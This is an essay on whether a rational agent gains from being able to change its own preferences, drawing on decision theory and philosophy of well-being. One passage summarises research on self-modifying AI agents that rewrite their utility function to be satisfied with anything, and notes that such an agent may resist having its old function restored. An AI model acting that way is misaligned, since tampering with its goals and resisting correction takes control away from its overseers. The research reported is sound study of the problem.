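# Whether a Rational Decision Maker Is Better Off with Malleable or Stable Preferences

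## Preferences, utility and what it means to control them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Decision theorists usually take the wants as given and ask how well the agent can satisfy them. But wants change, and people can sometimes help to change their own. For example, a cellist who wants a seat in a professional orchestra and has failed every audition for six years can practise more, buy a better instrument or apply abroad. She can also try to change what she wants, so that she would rather teach the cello than play in an orchestra. If either effort succeeds, she will have what she wants.

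Descartes recommended the second route in *Discourse on the Method*, where he made it a maxim to change his desires before trying to change the order of the world. He thought a person should first do his best with things outside him, and then regard whatever he still failed to get as absolutely impossible. Descartes believed this would be enough to stop the person wanting it. Whether following this advice makes someone better off depends on what "better off" means, so the usual terms of decision theory require some care.

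### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), stress that a preference always belongs to some agent and always compares two things. A cellist who ranks an orchestra seat above a teaching post has a preference in this sense, but merely wanting the seat is not one. Suppose the cellist also ranks a teaching post above leaving music altogether.

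A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For a short list of outcomes, such numbers exist as long as the ranking covers every pair and contains no cycles. If the numbers only have to represent the ranking, any numbers in the right order will do, so 100, 2 and 1 describe the cellist's preferences as correctly as 3, 2 and 1.

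Theorists use choices between gambles to give meaning to the gaps between utility numbers. Frank Ramsey proposed the method in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined it in 1944. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, gives the example of an agent with a utility of 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. An even chance of chocolate or nothing has an expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities) of 4. Vanilla for certain has 5, and a 70% chance of chocolate has 5.6, so the agent prefers the 70% chance of chocolate. Doubling all the utilities, or adding 5 to each, would not change any choice between gambles. The step from vanilla to chocolate would still be 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla, and the agent's choices reveal only these relative sizes.

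An agent's preferences determine its utility function only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, much as the facts about heat leave open whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit. A utility of 8 is therefore neither large nor small in itself, which makes it hard to compare utilities once an agent can exchange one utility function for another.

### Utility and well-being

Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, and this older meaning still causes confusion. They explained a person's preference for tea over coffee by saying that tea gave more pleasure. As Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff recount, Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately. Economists then started from preferences instead and used utility numbers only to describe them.

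Leonard Savage, who gave decision theory one of its standard sets of axioms in 1954, warned against confusing the new utility with the old. John Quiggin cites the warning in *Expected utility* (2002), together with Peter Wakker's remark that it is disputable whether utilities inferred from choices between gambles apply to questions of welfare. Paul Samuelson was blunter in 1937, when he disavowed any connection between welfare and the utility in his model of choice over time.

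In the modern sense, a utility of 5 for vanilla summarises how a person chooses; it is not something the person chooses vanilla to obtain. Preferences reflect views about justice, loyalty to traditions and concern for other people as well as the person's own good. If someone prefers giving a kidney to a stranger over keeping it, giving it has, by definition, a higher utility for them, but they may be worse off afterwards. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff conclude that it does not seem possible to tie preference closely to both choice and welfare.

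Many arguments about choosing one's preferences need a link between preferences and welfare. According to the desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that the world satisfies their desires or preferences. If the theory is true, a utility function that represents someone's preferences also ranks outcomes by how good they are for that person. In the main rival theories, welfare consists of material conditions, such as food, shelter and health care, or states of mind, such as happiness.

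Few philosophers hold the theory in its simplest form, because people want some things out of ignorance or malice, and some things that defeat their other aims. The usual fix is to count only some preferences, or to count improved versions of them. Richard Arneson's version counts the preferences a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. The simple version counts preferences regardless of where they came from, so if the cellist trains herself to prefer teaching and gets a teaching post, satisfying her new preference counts just as much as satisfying the old one would have.

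### Fundamental and derived preferences

New information can change what someone wants without changing their utilities, and that is not the kind of change at issue here. Suppose a man at a party assigns a utility of 10 to drinking the wine safely, 8 to drinking water and −1,000 to dying. At first he thinks there is no chance that the wine is poisoned, so he prefers it to the water. He then hears that somebody may have poisoned it, and he puts the chance at one in ten. The expected utility of the wine falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −91, so he now prefers the water, although the three utilities have not changed.

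The preference between the glasses is a derived preference, meaning that he holds it because of his other preferences and his beliefs. A fundamental preference does not depend on the agent's other preferences in this way. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2010) describes the standard theory as one in which only derived preferences change. Agents revise their preferences over actions as they learn what their actions lead to, but their preferences over fully specified outcomes stay fixed.

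Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), argue that fundamental preferences change as well, and that information can be the cause. Their example is an outgoing person who receives a letter announcing the death of someone close and loses all taste for company. Given what the person already wanted, the news is no reason to rank a quiet evening above a party. Whether a change is fundamental or derived therefore depends on whether the new information and the old preferences together justify the new preference, not just on whether there was new information. If the cellist gives up on orchestras because she has always hated travelling and learns how much they travel, only a derived preference has changed.

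One objection is that no preference is fundamental. The philosopher Richard Bradley points out that even a liking for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that the chain of supporting preferences would then have to be either endless, which a finite mind could not store, or circular, which would be an odd way to justify preferences. Even if this reply is not conclusive, the distinction is useful as long as some preferences can change in ways that the agent's beliefs and other wants do not determine.

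Preferences can change without the agent learning anything. Dietrich and List propose a model in which preferences depend on which properties of the options the agent is attending to. An agent who has both health and sweetness in mind may rank a healthy cake that is not sweet above a sweet one that is unhealthy. When only sweetness is salient, the same agent reverses the ranking. A defender of fixed preferences can answer that the weight the agent gives to health against sweetness stayed constant and only attention changed. The model does work this way formally, so whether the agent's preferences count as stable depends on whether the term refers to the ranking of the cakes or to the underlying weights.

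### Control, drift and influence

People also have second-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. A common example is the addict who prefers smoking to not smoking but would prefer not to have that preference. A second-order preference gives a person a motive to change a preference but not the ability to do so.

Many changes of preference happen without anyone aiming at them. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) sorts preference changes by their causes. Some are drift, as when people move slowly from the political left to the right as they age, for no particular reason. Others are abrupt, as when people change their values after the diagnosis of a serious illness. Some follow from the person's own choice. A recruit who dislikes conformity may join the police knowing that officers nearly always absorb the values of their colleagues. Other people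 can also cause the change. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to bring a reluctant citizen to adopt a child, whom the citizen then comes to love.

Control over preferences here means the range of utility functions that an agent can deliberately adopt. Drift and manipulation by a government or an advertiser do not add to that range. A person whose tastes follow every advertisement has very malleable preferences but may have no control over them. Someone with a great deal of control may never use it, and so have preferences as stable as those of a person with none. The police recruit is a mixed case. If he takes the job for the salary and merely foresees that it will change his values, he has not set out to change them, but he could have taken the job for that purpose, so the utility function it gives him is within his range. An agent's range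 can be as narrow as a single utility function that he cannot change, or so wide that he can adopt any utility function without giving anything up.

It is unclear how much of this control people could have, even in principle. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff report an argument by Elijah Millgram about a car salesman who, to sell better, makes himself prefer the useless accessories his firm offers. When the firm lays him off and offers him a car with all of them, he remembers how he acquired the preference and declines to act on it. Millgram concludes that the preference was never genuine, and that a person can come to want something at will only if they forget having done so or also take on the further commitments that go with really wanting it. The case is a good argument against sudden self-persuasion, but a weaker one against the cellist's slower method of taking pupils and letting the work give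 her reasons to care about it.

### Why economists assumed fixed preferences

Economists long had a different reason for leaving such questions alone. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. They argued that a change in tastes is a poor explanation because it could be used to explain any behaviour. An economist could, for example, explain a rise in concert-going by saying that people came to like concerts more. Stigler and Becker called such appeals "a convenient crutch". An economist who holds tastes constant has to look for a change in prices or incomes instead.

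As one test case, Stigler and Becker explained why people who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it, without assuming that their tastes change. They supposed that listening builds a skill, so a practised listener gets more appreciation out of an hour than a novice does. Each unit of appreciation then takes less time, so people consume more of it, though their underlying preference for music appreciation stays the same. Stigler and Becker treated addiction, advertising and fashion in a similar way.

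On this approach, the cellist's second route is a version of the first, because she always wanted something like musical accomplishment and years with pupils have made her better at getting it from lessons. But Stigler and Becker offered stable tastes as a working hypothesis. They said it could not be proved directly and deserved acceptance only if it gave more useful results. It gives economists a reason to try other explanations before concluding that tastes have changed, but it does not show that people cannot change what they fundamentally want.

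People may also not have fixed rankings in the first place. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, argues that forming a complete and stable ranking of everything one might want would waste mental effort, and that a sensible person settles preferences when a choice requires it. She retells a joke in which a baseball umpire insists that pitches are nothing until he calls them. When Hill bought a digital camera, she similarly had little idea at first which features mattered to her, and she thinks that doing the same searches in a different order might have led her to another camera.

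Hill also cites an experiment in which many people preferred money to an expensive pen, but many more chose the expensive pen when a cheap pen was also offered. She does not consider this a mistake in reasoning, because for a small decision, a rough rule such as taking the option that clearly beats one of the others may work better than a careful ranking. She grants that some preferences, such as the preference for staying out of jail, are fixed enough for most purposes.

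Hill's cases are evidence that preferences are not fixed, but not that people control them. In one, a woman who has just moved to a new city decides she wants a dog after an energetic walk with a friend's dog. If she had joined a gym the week before, she might not have felt she needed the exercise. The order of events determined her preference, and she did not choose that order to produce it.

### The question

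Suppose two agents start with the same preferences, beliefs and feasible outcomes, meaning the outcomes they can bring about by acting in the world. The first agent cannot change its utility function, while the second can deliberately adopt a different one within some range. Is the second agent better off, and does widening the range make it even better off?

Whether a change in preferences makes an agent better off depends on which utility function is used to assess it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Is it rational to modify one's utility function?*, contrasts two standards. An agent might judge every change by its current utility function and refuse any that would lower expected utility by that measure. Or it might seek the highest utility by any means, adopting a new function whenever that would yield a higher expected number. Judged by her original utility function, a cellist who ends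 up happily teaching has got her second choice, but judged by her new one, she has got her first.

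## The argument that more control over preferences brings more utility

Suppose it is right to judge the cellist by her new utility function. This is the later standpoint, from which we judge a change by the preferences the agent has afterwards. The argument for control over preferences is then that an agent who can adopt other utility functions can reach at least as high a utility as an otherwise identical agent who cannot, and widening the range of functions never lowers the highest utility she can reach.

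### The formal core

Let X be the set of feasible outcomes and K the set of utility functions the agent can adopt, including the one it already has. The agent picks a function u from K and an outcome x from X, and gets u(x), the number that the chosen function assigns to the chosen outcome. The best it can reach is

V(K) = the maximum of u(x), over all u in K and all x in X.

Now let K′ be a wider range that contains everything in K. The agent can still choose any pair of a function and an outcome that it could choose before. One of those pairs gave V(K), so V(K′) cannot be lower. In symbols, if K ⊆ K′, then V(K) ≤ V(K′).

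A supermarket that adds a cheese counter and removes nothing cannot make the best dinner available to a customer worse, because the customer can ignore the cheese, but it may not make that dinner better either. Similarly, a wider range of utility functions cannot lower the most utility an agent can get, but it adds nothing if no new function assigns any feasible outcome more utility than the agent already gets, or if the agent already has the highest utility the scale allows.

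This proof works for the maximum of any function over any set, so there is little to dispute in it. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny either that V(K) measures how well off the agent can be or that a real agent can reach V(K).

Descartes recommended changing one's own preferences long before the idea was put into formal notation. In 1982 John Rawls pointed out that if the satisfaction of preferences is all that matters, people must be "ready to consider any new convictions and aims", and must give up attachments and loyalties when that promises more satisfaction overall. Zinke quotes Rawls in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, which discusses preference utilitarianism, the view that an action is morally good if it maximises the overall satisfaction of preferences. If Ann has a banana and would prefer an apple, someone could give her an apple or get her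 to prefer the banana. Zinke notes that the theory's basic principle favours neither method, although utilitarians usually have in mind giving her the apple.

### Wine, beer and water

Suppose an agent can get beer or water but not wine. Its original utility function gives wine 10, beer 4 and water 1, so it drinks the beer and gets a utility of 4. The table adds two utility functions it might be able to adopt.

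| Utility function | Wine (not feasible) | Beer | Water | Best feasible utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Beer lover's | 5 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Indifferent | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the agent can become a beer lover, its utility rises to 8, although it drinks the same beer as before. If it can also come to rate everything at 10, it gets 10 whether it drinks beer or water. A utility function that gave wine 9 and both other drinks 3 would have added nothing. If a shop next door had sold wine, no new function would have helped, because the agent would already have had a utility of 10.

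The example assumes that utility cannot exceed 10. Without a maximum, the agent could always find a function that gives beer a higher utility, so there would be no highest utility to reach.

Control over preferences can make control over the world less valuable. Making wine feasible raises the best utility from 4 to 10 for an agent with only the original function. An agent that can also become a beer lover gains 2, and one that can become indifferent gains nothing. But each kind of control can also be useless without the other. Suppose the agent could buy a cider press and could adopt a cider lover's function, which gives cider 9 and every other drink 0. The original function gives cider 1. If the agent starts with only the original function, adding just the press or just the new function leaves its best utility at 4, while adding both raises it to 9.

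### When a change stops paying

So far the agent has lost no utility in the process of changing its preferences. Now let c(u) be the utility it loses in adopting the function u, with no loss for keeping the original function. The agent now maximises u(x) − c(u). Becoming a beer lover raises its utility from 4 to 8, so the change is worthwhile if c(u) is less than 4. Becoming indifferent is better than keeping the original function if c(u) is less than 6.

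If both changes are possible, the agent should choose indifference over a taste for beer only if becoming indifferent uses up less than 2 extra units of utility. Acquiring the taste might use up 1 unit, through a few evenings of unpleasant pints, while becoming indifferent might use up 5, through years of ascetic training. The net utilities are then 7 and 5, so the agent does best to acquire the taste for beer and make no further change.

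Burdens like these do not weaken the main argument, because an agent can always choose not to take them on. A wider range of possible preferences can do harm only if merely having it is a burden. For example, a person might spend years learning to reshape their tastes and then find no new ones worth adopting.

Some costs also reduce what is feasible. Suppose a hypnotist can make the agent a beer lover for the price of a beer, and the agent has only enough money for one beer. After paying the hypnotist, the agent can afford only water, which gives a beer lover a utility of 2. It would have done better to keep its old preferences and buy the beer. If the hypnotist can make the agent indifferent for the same fee, the agent gets a utility of 10 even from water.

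### The two endpoints

An agent has fully stable preferences when K contains only its original utility function and it cannot change that function. V(K) is then the highest utility that this function gives to any feasible outcome, and finding that outcome is the usual problem of decision theory. Such an agent can improve its position only by acting on the world. In the drinks example, it has one decision to make. Over a lifetime, it might save up for wine, move to a town that sells it or plant vines.

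At the other endpoint, the agent has fully self-chosen preferences. It can adopt any utility function without penalty, which in the example means any function with values from 0 to 10. V(K) is then 10 whatever outcomes are feasible, because K includes the function that gives 10 to everything. The agent can still do everything the stable agent can do, but once it adopts that function, its utility will be 10 whether it drinks beer, drinks water or sits still for the rest of the day.

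An agent that can choose its preferences can get a utility of 10 by being indifferent and valuing every outcome at 10. It can also get 10 by becoming a beer lover, who values beer at 10 and everything else at 0, if there is beer. Indifference is safer if the agent has to settle its preferences before it knows whether there is beer. With a one in ten chance that the beer has run out, the beer lover has an expected utility of 9, while the indifferent agent still has 10.

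Zinke describes similar extremes in ethics. Radical world-directed utilitarianism counts an action as good if it maximises the satisfaction of the preferences people already have. Radical preference-directed utilitarianism counts only the satisfaction that comes from fitting preferences to the facts. Zinke calls the second view a nonstarter and defends a liberal view that allows both changing the world to fit preferences and changing preferences to fit the world. An agent with fully self-chosen preferences can do both, so the liberal view is the closest match. The radical preference-directed view better suits a prisoner who has one feasible outcome and can adopt any utility function.

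Zinke raises a difficulty for the liberal view. On that view, an agent can maximize utility by deleting every unsatisfied preference and then creating the strongest possible preference for whatever is the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon happens to be even, the agent should come to want that very much.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) give a closely related formal model of artificial agents that can rewrite themselves in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have next. Every utility function assigns numbers between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. If only one utility function is available, the model reduces to the standard agent with a fixed goal.

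Suppose instead that the agent can adopt any utility function and evaluates each step by the function it has just chosen. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent then maximizes its utility by always choosing the function that gives 1 to everything, whatever it does in the world. Its total utility is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9, which is the most any agent in the model can get. They also proved that an agent that foresees the effects of a change and evaluates them by its current function will make no change that affects its behaviour. The result therefore depends on which function the agent uses to evaluate outcomes.

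Everitt and colleagues describe a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It receives rewards that depend on whether its moves are legal and whether either side has won. A bug in the interface also lets the agent type a command that sets its own utility function to 1 for everything. After that, it no longer needs to play good chess, but it may still have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old function, because it is still adding up the utilities of future steps and the old function would lower them. They left open when such an agent would try to survive and when it would not care about being shut down.

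### Why it seems sensible to want cheap things

A milder version of the argument sounds sensible. In an essay for the American Institute for Economic Research, the economist Michael Munger imagined a shop in a mall that sells preferences. Near the front are very cheap ones, such as a preference for potato chips over fresh homemade bread, and for the bread over caviar. The liquor section has a preference for wine coolers over Californian red blends, and for the blends over French champagne. Someone with that preference would never buy champagne, even if they could afford it, because they like wine coolers better.

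Munger concluded that people should want to like cheap things, and that it is irrational for a poor person to cultivate a taste for expensive ones. In the model's terms, a shopper's budget determines which outcomes are feasible. Nearly everyone can afford wine coolers, so a person who comes to like them best can have their favourite drink. A rich person can already afford champagne and may gain nothing from the cheaper taste. Munger allowed that a rich person might choose the expensive taste because they want to be someone who can tell vintages apart, which is a second-order preference.

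The word "price" covers two different costs in this story. Munger says that the preference for chips is cheap because the person who has it can be happy eating cheap food. That is the cost of satisfying the preference, which is separate from the cost of acquiring it, c(u) in the model. If cheap tastes are as useful as he suggests, a real shop could charge a lot for them.

The preferences on sale are also only rankings. A person who puts chips above bread and caviar likes chips best of the three, but may not enjoy them as much as a caviar lover enjoys caviar. Munger raised a similar question about his own taste in wine. He loves wine but drinks it from a box, and says he can tell red from white only by sight, while his friend Geoff Brennan has a large and expensive cellar. Munger wondered whether he would be happier with a more discerning taste, and whether one person can compare the happiness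 that different tastes would bring.

In *The Taste Approach*, Otterholt measures tastes by what they cost to satisfy. If I is a person's income and C is the cost of their tastes, their well-being is W = I/C. Someone with an income of 100 and a taste cost of 10 has a well-being of 10. Halving the taste cost or doubling the income would raise this to 20. Otterholt thinks governments should consider influencing tastes, partly because the planet's resources are finite while people's potential well-being may have no corresponding limit. The formula is more a definition than a discovery about people, since C is the income a person needs for each unit of well-being.

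Munger's advice is mainly for the poor, but in Otterholt's formula the rich gain more from cheaper tastes. Halving a taste cost of 10 adds 2 units of well-being for someone with an income of 20, and 10 units for the person with an income of 100. In the drinks example, someone who can already afford wine gains nothing, because they are at the top of the scale. So who benefits most from cheap tastes depends partly on whether well-being has an upper limit.

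The argument also works without money. *The Desire Machine*, a paper on the desire-satisfaction theory, considers a person who could form a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. Whichever desire they formed, they would then favour it, so their later preferences alone don't settle which to form. Woodworking is much easier to achieve, which seems to break the tie. But if easily satisfied desires are better than difficult ones, desires that are already satisfied should be better still. Someone who takes Munger's advice because it raises V(K) has the same reason to go on to fully self-chosen preferences, unless changing becomes too burdensome or the argument rests on a false premise.

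### The premises

The inequality V(K) ≤ V(K′) is a fact about maximums. Concluding from it that the agent with more control is better off requires at least five premises.

- Utilities under different functions share a scale. The argument treats the beer lover's 8 as more than the original agent's 4, although doubling every number in the original function would also give beer 8 without changing any preference.
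- The later preferences are the judge. By its original function, an agent that becomes indifferent and drinks water has gone from 4 to 1.
- Every satisfied preference counts. It makes no difference what the preference is for, or whether the agent adopted it only because it was easy to satisfy.
- The agent foresees the effects of a change, including what it will want and do afterwards.
- Nobody else reacts to the change. The feasible outcomes would not stay the same if, for example, the barman raised the price of beer on learning how much the agent now likes it.

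Foresight matters most when a change is hard to undo. Suppose an attempt to become a beer lover might instead leave the agent disgusted by beer, so that it drinks water and gets a utility of 1. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected utility is 8p + (1 − p), which is greater than 4 only if p is above 3/7 (about 43%). An agent that mistakenly thinks success is certain will make the attempt even when p is much lower.

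Everitt and colleagues also studied an agent that ignores how changing itself will affect its later choices. They proved that it is indifferent between modifying itself and staying as it is, so it may harm itself by accident. In their sense, a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock has modified itself, even though it hasn't rewritten any code.

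## The objection that such an agent could be satisfied with anything

An agent with fully self-chosen preferences can get a utility of 10 from beer, from water or from sitting still all day. If the five premises are true, that agent is as well off as anyone can be. Many philosophers doubt that anyone could become so well off so easily, and they have defended this doubt with thought experiments in which a pill or machine changes a person's wants to match the facts.

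### Two pills, a machine and a pilot

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, tried to define which of the lives open to a person is the most prudent, judged by that person's own preferences over the whole of life. On his account, prudent people try to get what they want and also, where they can, to want what they get. But different lives would give the same person different preferences. Bricker considered two rules for comparing such lives, and used an example involving a pill to choose between them.

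The pill makes whoever takes it the willing slave of a wicked master. The slave's life is miserable and has a negative utility even by his own preferences. But the pill also gives him a bias toward the actual, so he always prefers what happened to what might have happened. If he refuses the pill, he will have a life with a positive utility. Bricker gave no figures, but these would fit his description:

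| Whose preferences | Utility of the slave's life | Utility of the free life |
|---|---|---|
| The slave's | −5 | −8 |
| The free person's | −10 | 6 |

One rule counts a life as prudent if the person living it prefers it to every other life he could have had. The slave's life passes this test because, by his own preferences, it scores −5 and the free life −8. The free life passes too. A second rule compares how well each life satisfies the preferences of the person living it, and by that measure the free life scores higher, 6 to −5. Bricker chose the second rule because, he pointed out, under the first a race of people born with a bias toward the actual could never do anything imprudent.

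The slave ranks his own life first but still gets very little satisfaction from it, so a person can prefer whatever happens without being satisfied with it. The argument for control over preferences compares levels of satisfaction, so it gives nobody a reason to take this pill.

Bricker described a complacency pill that gives whoever takes it a utility function assigning a high utility to every life open to them. From then on, they are completely satisfied, whatever happens. Before taking the pill, they find such artificial contentment abhorrent, and they would continue to if they never took it. Their preferences would still be better satisfied with the pill than without it, so they have a reason to take it if being better off means having better satisfied preferences.

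Bricker's way of comparing lives looks more sensible in a milder case. A would-be philosopher hates the thought of country life, but his only job offer is in the Black Hills of Wyoming. His alternative is to drive a taxi in New York. If he moved, he would soon prefer the country to the city, and he would be far more satisfied than if he had stayed to drive a taxi. Bricker thought that moving was the prudent choice, and that how the man would feel about Wyoming as a taxi driver is irrelevant. The complacency pill seems to differ from the move only in degree.

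Age affects the calculation because Bricker judged each life by the average utility a person assigns to it over all their years. Suppose someone will live to 80 and can expect an average of 4 without the pill. They rate the drugged life at −2 before taking the pill and at 10 afterwards. If they take it at 20, the average is (20 × −2 + 60 × 10)/80 = 7, so they should take it. If they take it at 60, they will have rated the drugged life at −2 for most of their years, and the average is only 1, so they should not.

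Paul Forrester's *The Desire Machine* (2024) applies the objection to a more specific case, a machine that alters a person's brain so that they desire everything that actually happens. They then return to ordinary life, where nothing frustrates them any more. They also lose any motivation to change things, and slide into what Forrester calls a pitiable lethargy.

Forrester modelled the case on Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people a convincing simulation of any experience they want. Most people think that plugging into the machine would be bad for them, which is a problem for hedonism, the view that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant. Defenders of the desire-satisfaction theory can easily explain why it would be bad, since someone who wants to climb a mountain and only seems to climb one has not got what they wanted. They cannot give that explanation in Forrester's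 case, because everything the person wants really does happen.

The complacency pill and the desire machine both change nearly everything a person cares about, and both are much easier than getting what the person originally wanted. A reader might therefore object to the scale of the change or to its laziness. An example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey has neither feature. Faith is a pilot who wants to be an astronaut. She can become one, or she can take a pill that will make her want to stay a pilot instead. Both options are equally easy, and either way she will have what she then prefers.

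If both lives have a utility of 10 by the preferences she would have in them, Faith has no reason to favour space over the pill. Even a small risk of failure would then make the pill the better choice. Suppose she has a 5% chance of failing the last astronaut test, and that failure would leave her a disappointed pilot with a utility of 3. Her expected utility from taking the test is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 3 = 9.65, which is less than the pill's 10, so she should take the pill. This advice is odd, because she has a 95% chance of getting what she has always wanted.

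### Whether the satisfied life is a good one

These cases support three separate objections, which people often treat as one. The first is that a life in the desire machine is not good, so any theory that counts it as good is false. The second is that an agent with full control over its preferences has no reason to pursue one outcome over another. The third is that an agent choosing its preferences from scratch would have nothing to base the choice on.

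The objection that a satisfied life is not a good one counts against the desire-satisfaction theory but does not affect the mathematics. An economist who uses utility only to describe choices can agree that the desire machine raises a person's utility and deny that it benefits them, but someone who thinks that satisfied desires are what make a life good cannot consistently do both. Forrester asks what a person should do for their own good, and assumes that they should enter the machine exactly when it would make them better off.

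Richard Arneson thinks that subjectivists, who hold that a person's good depends only on that person's own attitudes, must accept the result to be consistent. If doing well is only a matter of having one's desires satisfied, it cannot matter whether this happens by changing the desires or by changing the world. On this view, people's uneasiness about the pill reflects some other value, which a subjectivist about well-being has already ruled out.

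Dorsey rejects this. He thinks prudence is not neutral between achieving what one prefers and preferring what one achieves, so a theory that treats the two alike leaves something out. He also argues that counting only the preferences a person would have if they were calm and well informed does not help. Faith's pill could change those preferences too. And however calm and well informed Faith was before and after taking it, the pill would still seem the wrong choice.

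Reversing the example would test this judgement. Suppose Faith has always wanted to be a pilot, and someone offers her a place in the astronaut programme together with a pill that will make her want it. If she would again do better to refuse the pill, then what matters is living up to a preference she already has. If readers now think she should take the pill and go to space, they were probably responding to the glamour of the job in the original example. The original example cannot separate these explanations, because in it Faith already prefers the more impressive life.

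There is also a case for accepting that satisfying such desires makes the agent better off. In *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, Bruckner (2016) argues that satisfying even a desire to count blades of grass or to collect a giant heap of lint adds to a person's well-being, provided that the person could give some account of the desire if asked. A lint collector might say that the heap is soft, or that nobody has ever built a bigger one. It is less clear that someone who has just used the desire machine could meet this condition, since the only account they could give of wanting it to be raining in Lisbon may be that it is raining there.

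Subjectivists can also try to rule out entering the desire machine by requiring a person's desires to be coherent. For example, a person should not want both a thing and its opposite, should not want what they know to be impossible, and should want the means to their ends. A change of desire would be rational if it started from the person's existing desires and made the whole set more coherent. Leaving a job to suit a growing interest in gardening could pass this test, but entering the machine would fail it because the new desires do not grow out of the old ones.

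Forrester objects to this proposal because desires seem to have no equivalent of observation, which keeps supplying new material from outside when people make their beliefs coherent. Dorsey once suggested that people's judgements of a life they have lived could play that role. Forrester objects that a person who had lived in the desire machine would praise it, and that each person has only one life to report on.

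The second complaint is that coherence is a poor guide to which changes in desire are good. An adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of the ones they had at five, yet the change was not a mistake. A person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires.

Faith's pill is a problem for the coherence test, since wanting to remain a pilot might fit with her other desires just as well as wanting to be an astronaut. The test also applies only to changes in desires. It may show that a person should not enter the machine, but somebody who has spent their whole life in it would still count as doing very well. Forrester concludes that some desires are more fitting than others and that satisfying unfitting ones adds less to a person's life, which is no longer a purely subjectivist view.

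### Whether the pill ends the person

Bricker wanted to keep his way of comparing lives without recommending complacency. He first considered giving a say to every person that someone could have become. Most of them would despise the drugged life, so they would probably vote against the pill. But all these possible people, including those who had made every available mistake, would also have a say in judging an ordinary life. Bricker called them "a pretty shabby lot" and saw no reason to care what they thought.

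His preferred answer was that the pill kills whoever takes it. He doubted that the ever-complacent person who resulted would be him, or that the satisfied preferences would be his own. On this view, a sharp enough break in preferences amounts to death, so taking the pill is a kind of suicide. It would be prudent only if every other future were so bleak that the person would rather not exist.

This objection is reasonable for the desire machine, which leaves almost none of a person's concerns in place, but it does not work for Faith. She would wake up with the same friends, memories and love of flying, and with one fewer ambition. People often give up ambitions, and nobody thinks they have died as a result.

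Bricker suspected that survival comes in degrees, and said that a full theory of prudence would have to account for this. Perhaps a person should discount the utility of a future self in proportion to how much of the person has been lost. But then a very small change would bring only a very small discount, so Faith's pill would be nearly as good as becoming an astronaut. If she had even a modest chance of failing the test, the pill would be better.

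The Wyoming philosopher makes it even harder to say which changes in preference a person cannot survive. His tastes change a great deal, yet Bricker counted him as the same man throughout, presumably because the change was gradual and came from living among cattle. A patient could also change gradually, by taking the complacency pill in tiny doses over thirty years. If the patient survives this, the suicide reply rules out only taking the pill quickly. If not, Bricker needs to explain why the philosopher survives his own change.

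### Why full control leaves nothing to pursue

Suppose that none of this worries the agent, which is content to be satisfied by whatever means. It still has to decide what to do. In the notation of the formal argument, K is the range of utility functions the agent can adopt and X is the set of feasible outcomes. For each outcome x in X, let

W(x) = the maximum of u(x), over all u in K.

W(x) is the most utility the agent can get from outcome x if it fits its preferences to x. The highest utility it can get overall, V(K), is the largest value of W. The agent therefore has a reason to pursue one outcome over another when that outcome has a higher value of W.

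If the agent has only its original function, W is the same as that function, which gives beer 4 and water 1, so the agent should drink beer. If it can also become a beer lover, W gives beer 8 and water 2, so it should still drink beer. If it can also become a water lover, with a utility of 9 for water, W(water) rises to 9 and the agent should drink water, even though its original function and the beer lover's both rank beer above water.

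If the agent can choose its preferences freely, K contains a function that gives 10 to beer, one that gives 10 to water and one that gives 10 to sitting still. W(x) is therefore 10 for every feasible x. The agent can reach V(K) by pursuing anything, so the goal of reaching V(K) no longer determines what it should pursue. The same is true with much less control, provided the agent has either one function that gives 10 to everything or, for each outcome, a function that gives that outcome 10.

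The two ways of getting there leave the agent in very different states. It could adopt a peaked function, which gives 10 to one outcome and 0 to all others:

p(x) = 10 if x is the chosen outcome, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that can choose its preferences lacks guidance only about which utility function to adopt, since one that peaks on water would do as well as one that peaks on beer. Once it has adopted the one that peaks on beer, it has all the guidance it needs. It should get the beer, guard it and not spill it.

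The agent could instead adopt the indifferent function, i(x) = 10 for every outcome x. It would then have no guidance before or after the change. It would have no reason to cross the room for a drink or step out of the way of a falling object.

It is also strange to call this agent satisfied, because it ranks nothing above anything else and so has no preferences to satisfy. A function that gave 0 to every outcome would describe its choices just as well. People who think well-being consists in satisfying preferences could therefore deny that indifference does an agent any good. They would find it harder to deny that the peaked function does, since an agent that wants beer above all else and has beer has what it prefers.

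The person in the desire machine is in a third state. Their wants follow events, so they want beer if beer arrives and water if water arrives. After the event, their preferences are as definite as those of an agent with a peaked function. Before it, they can expect full satisfaction either way and have no reason to influence what happens. This helps explain the lethargy in Forrester's description, although lethargy isn't inevitable. If such a person is building a boat, they want to be building it, and habit might keep them at it for years.

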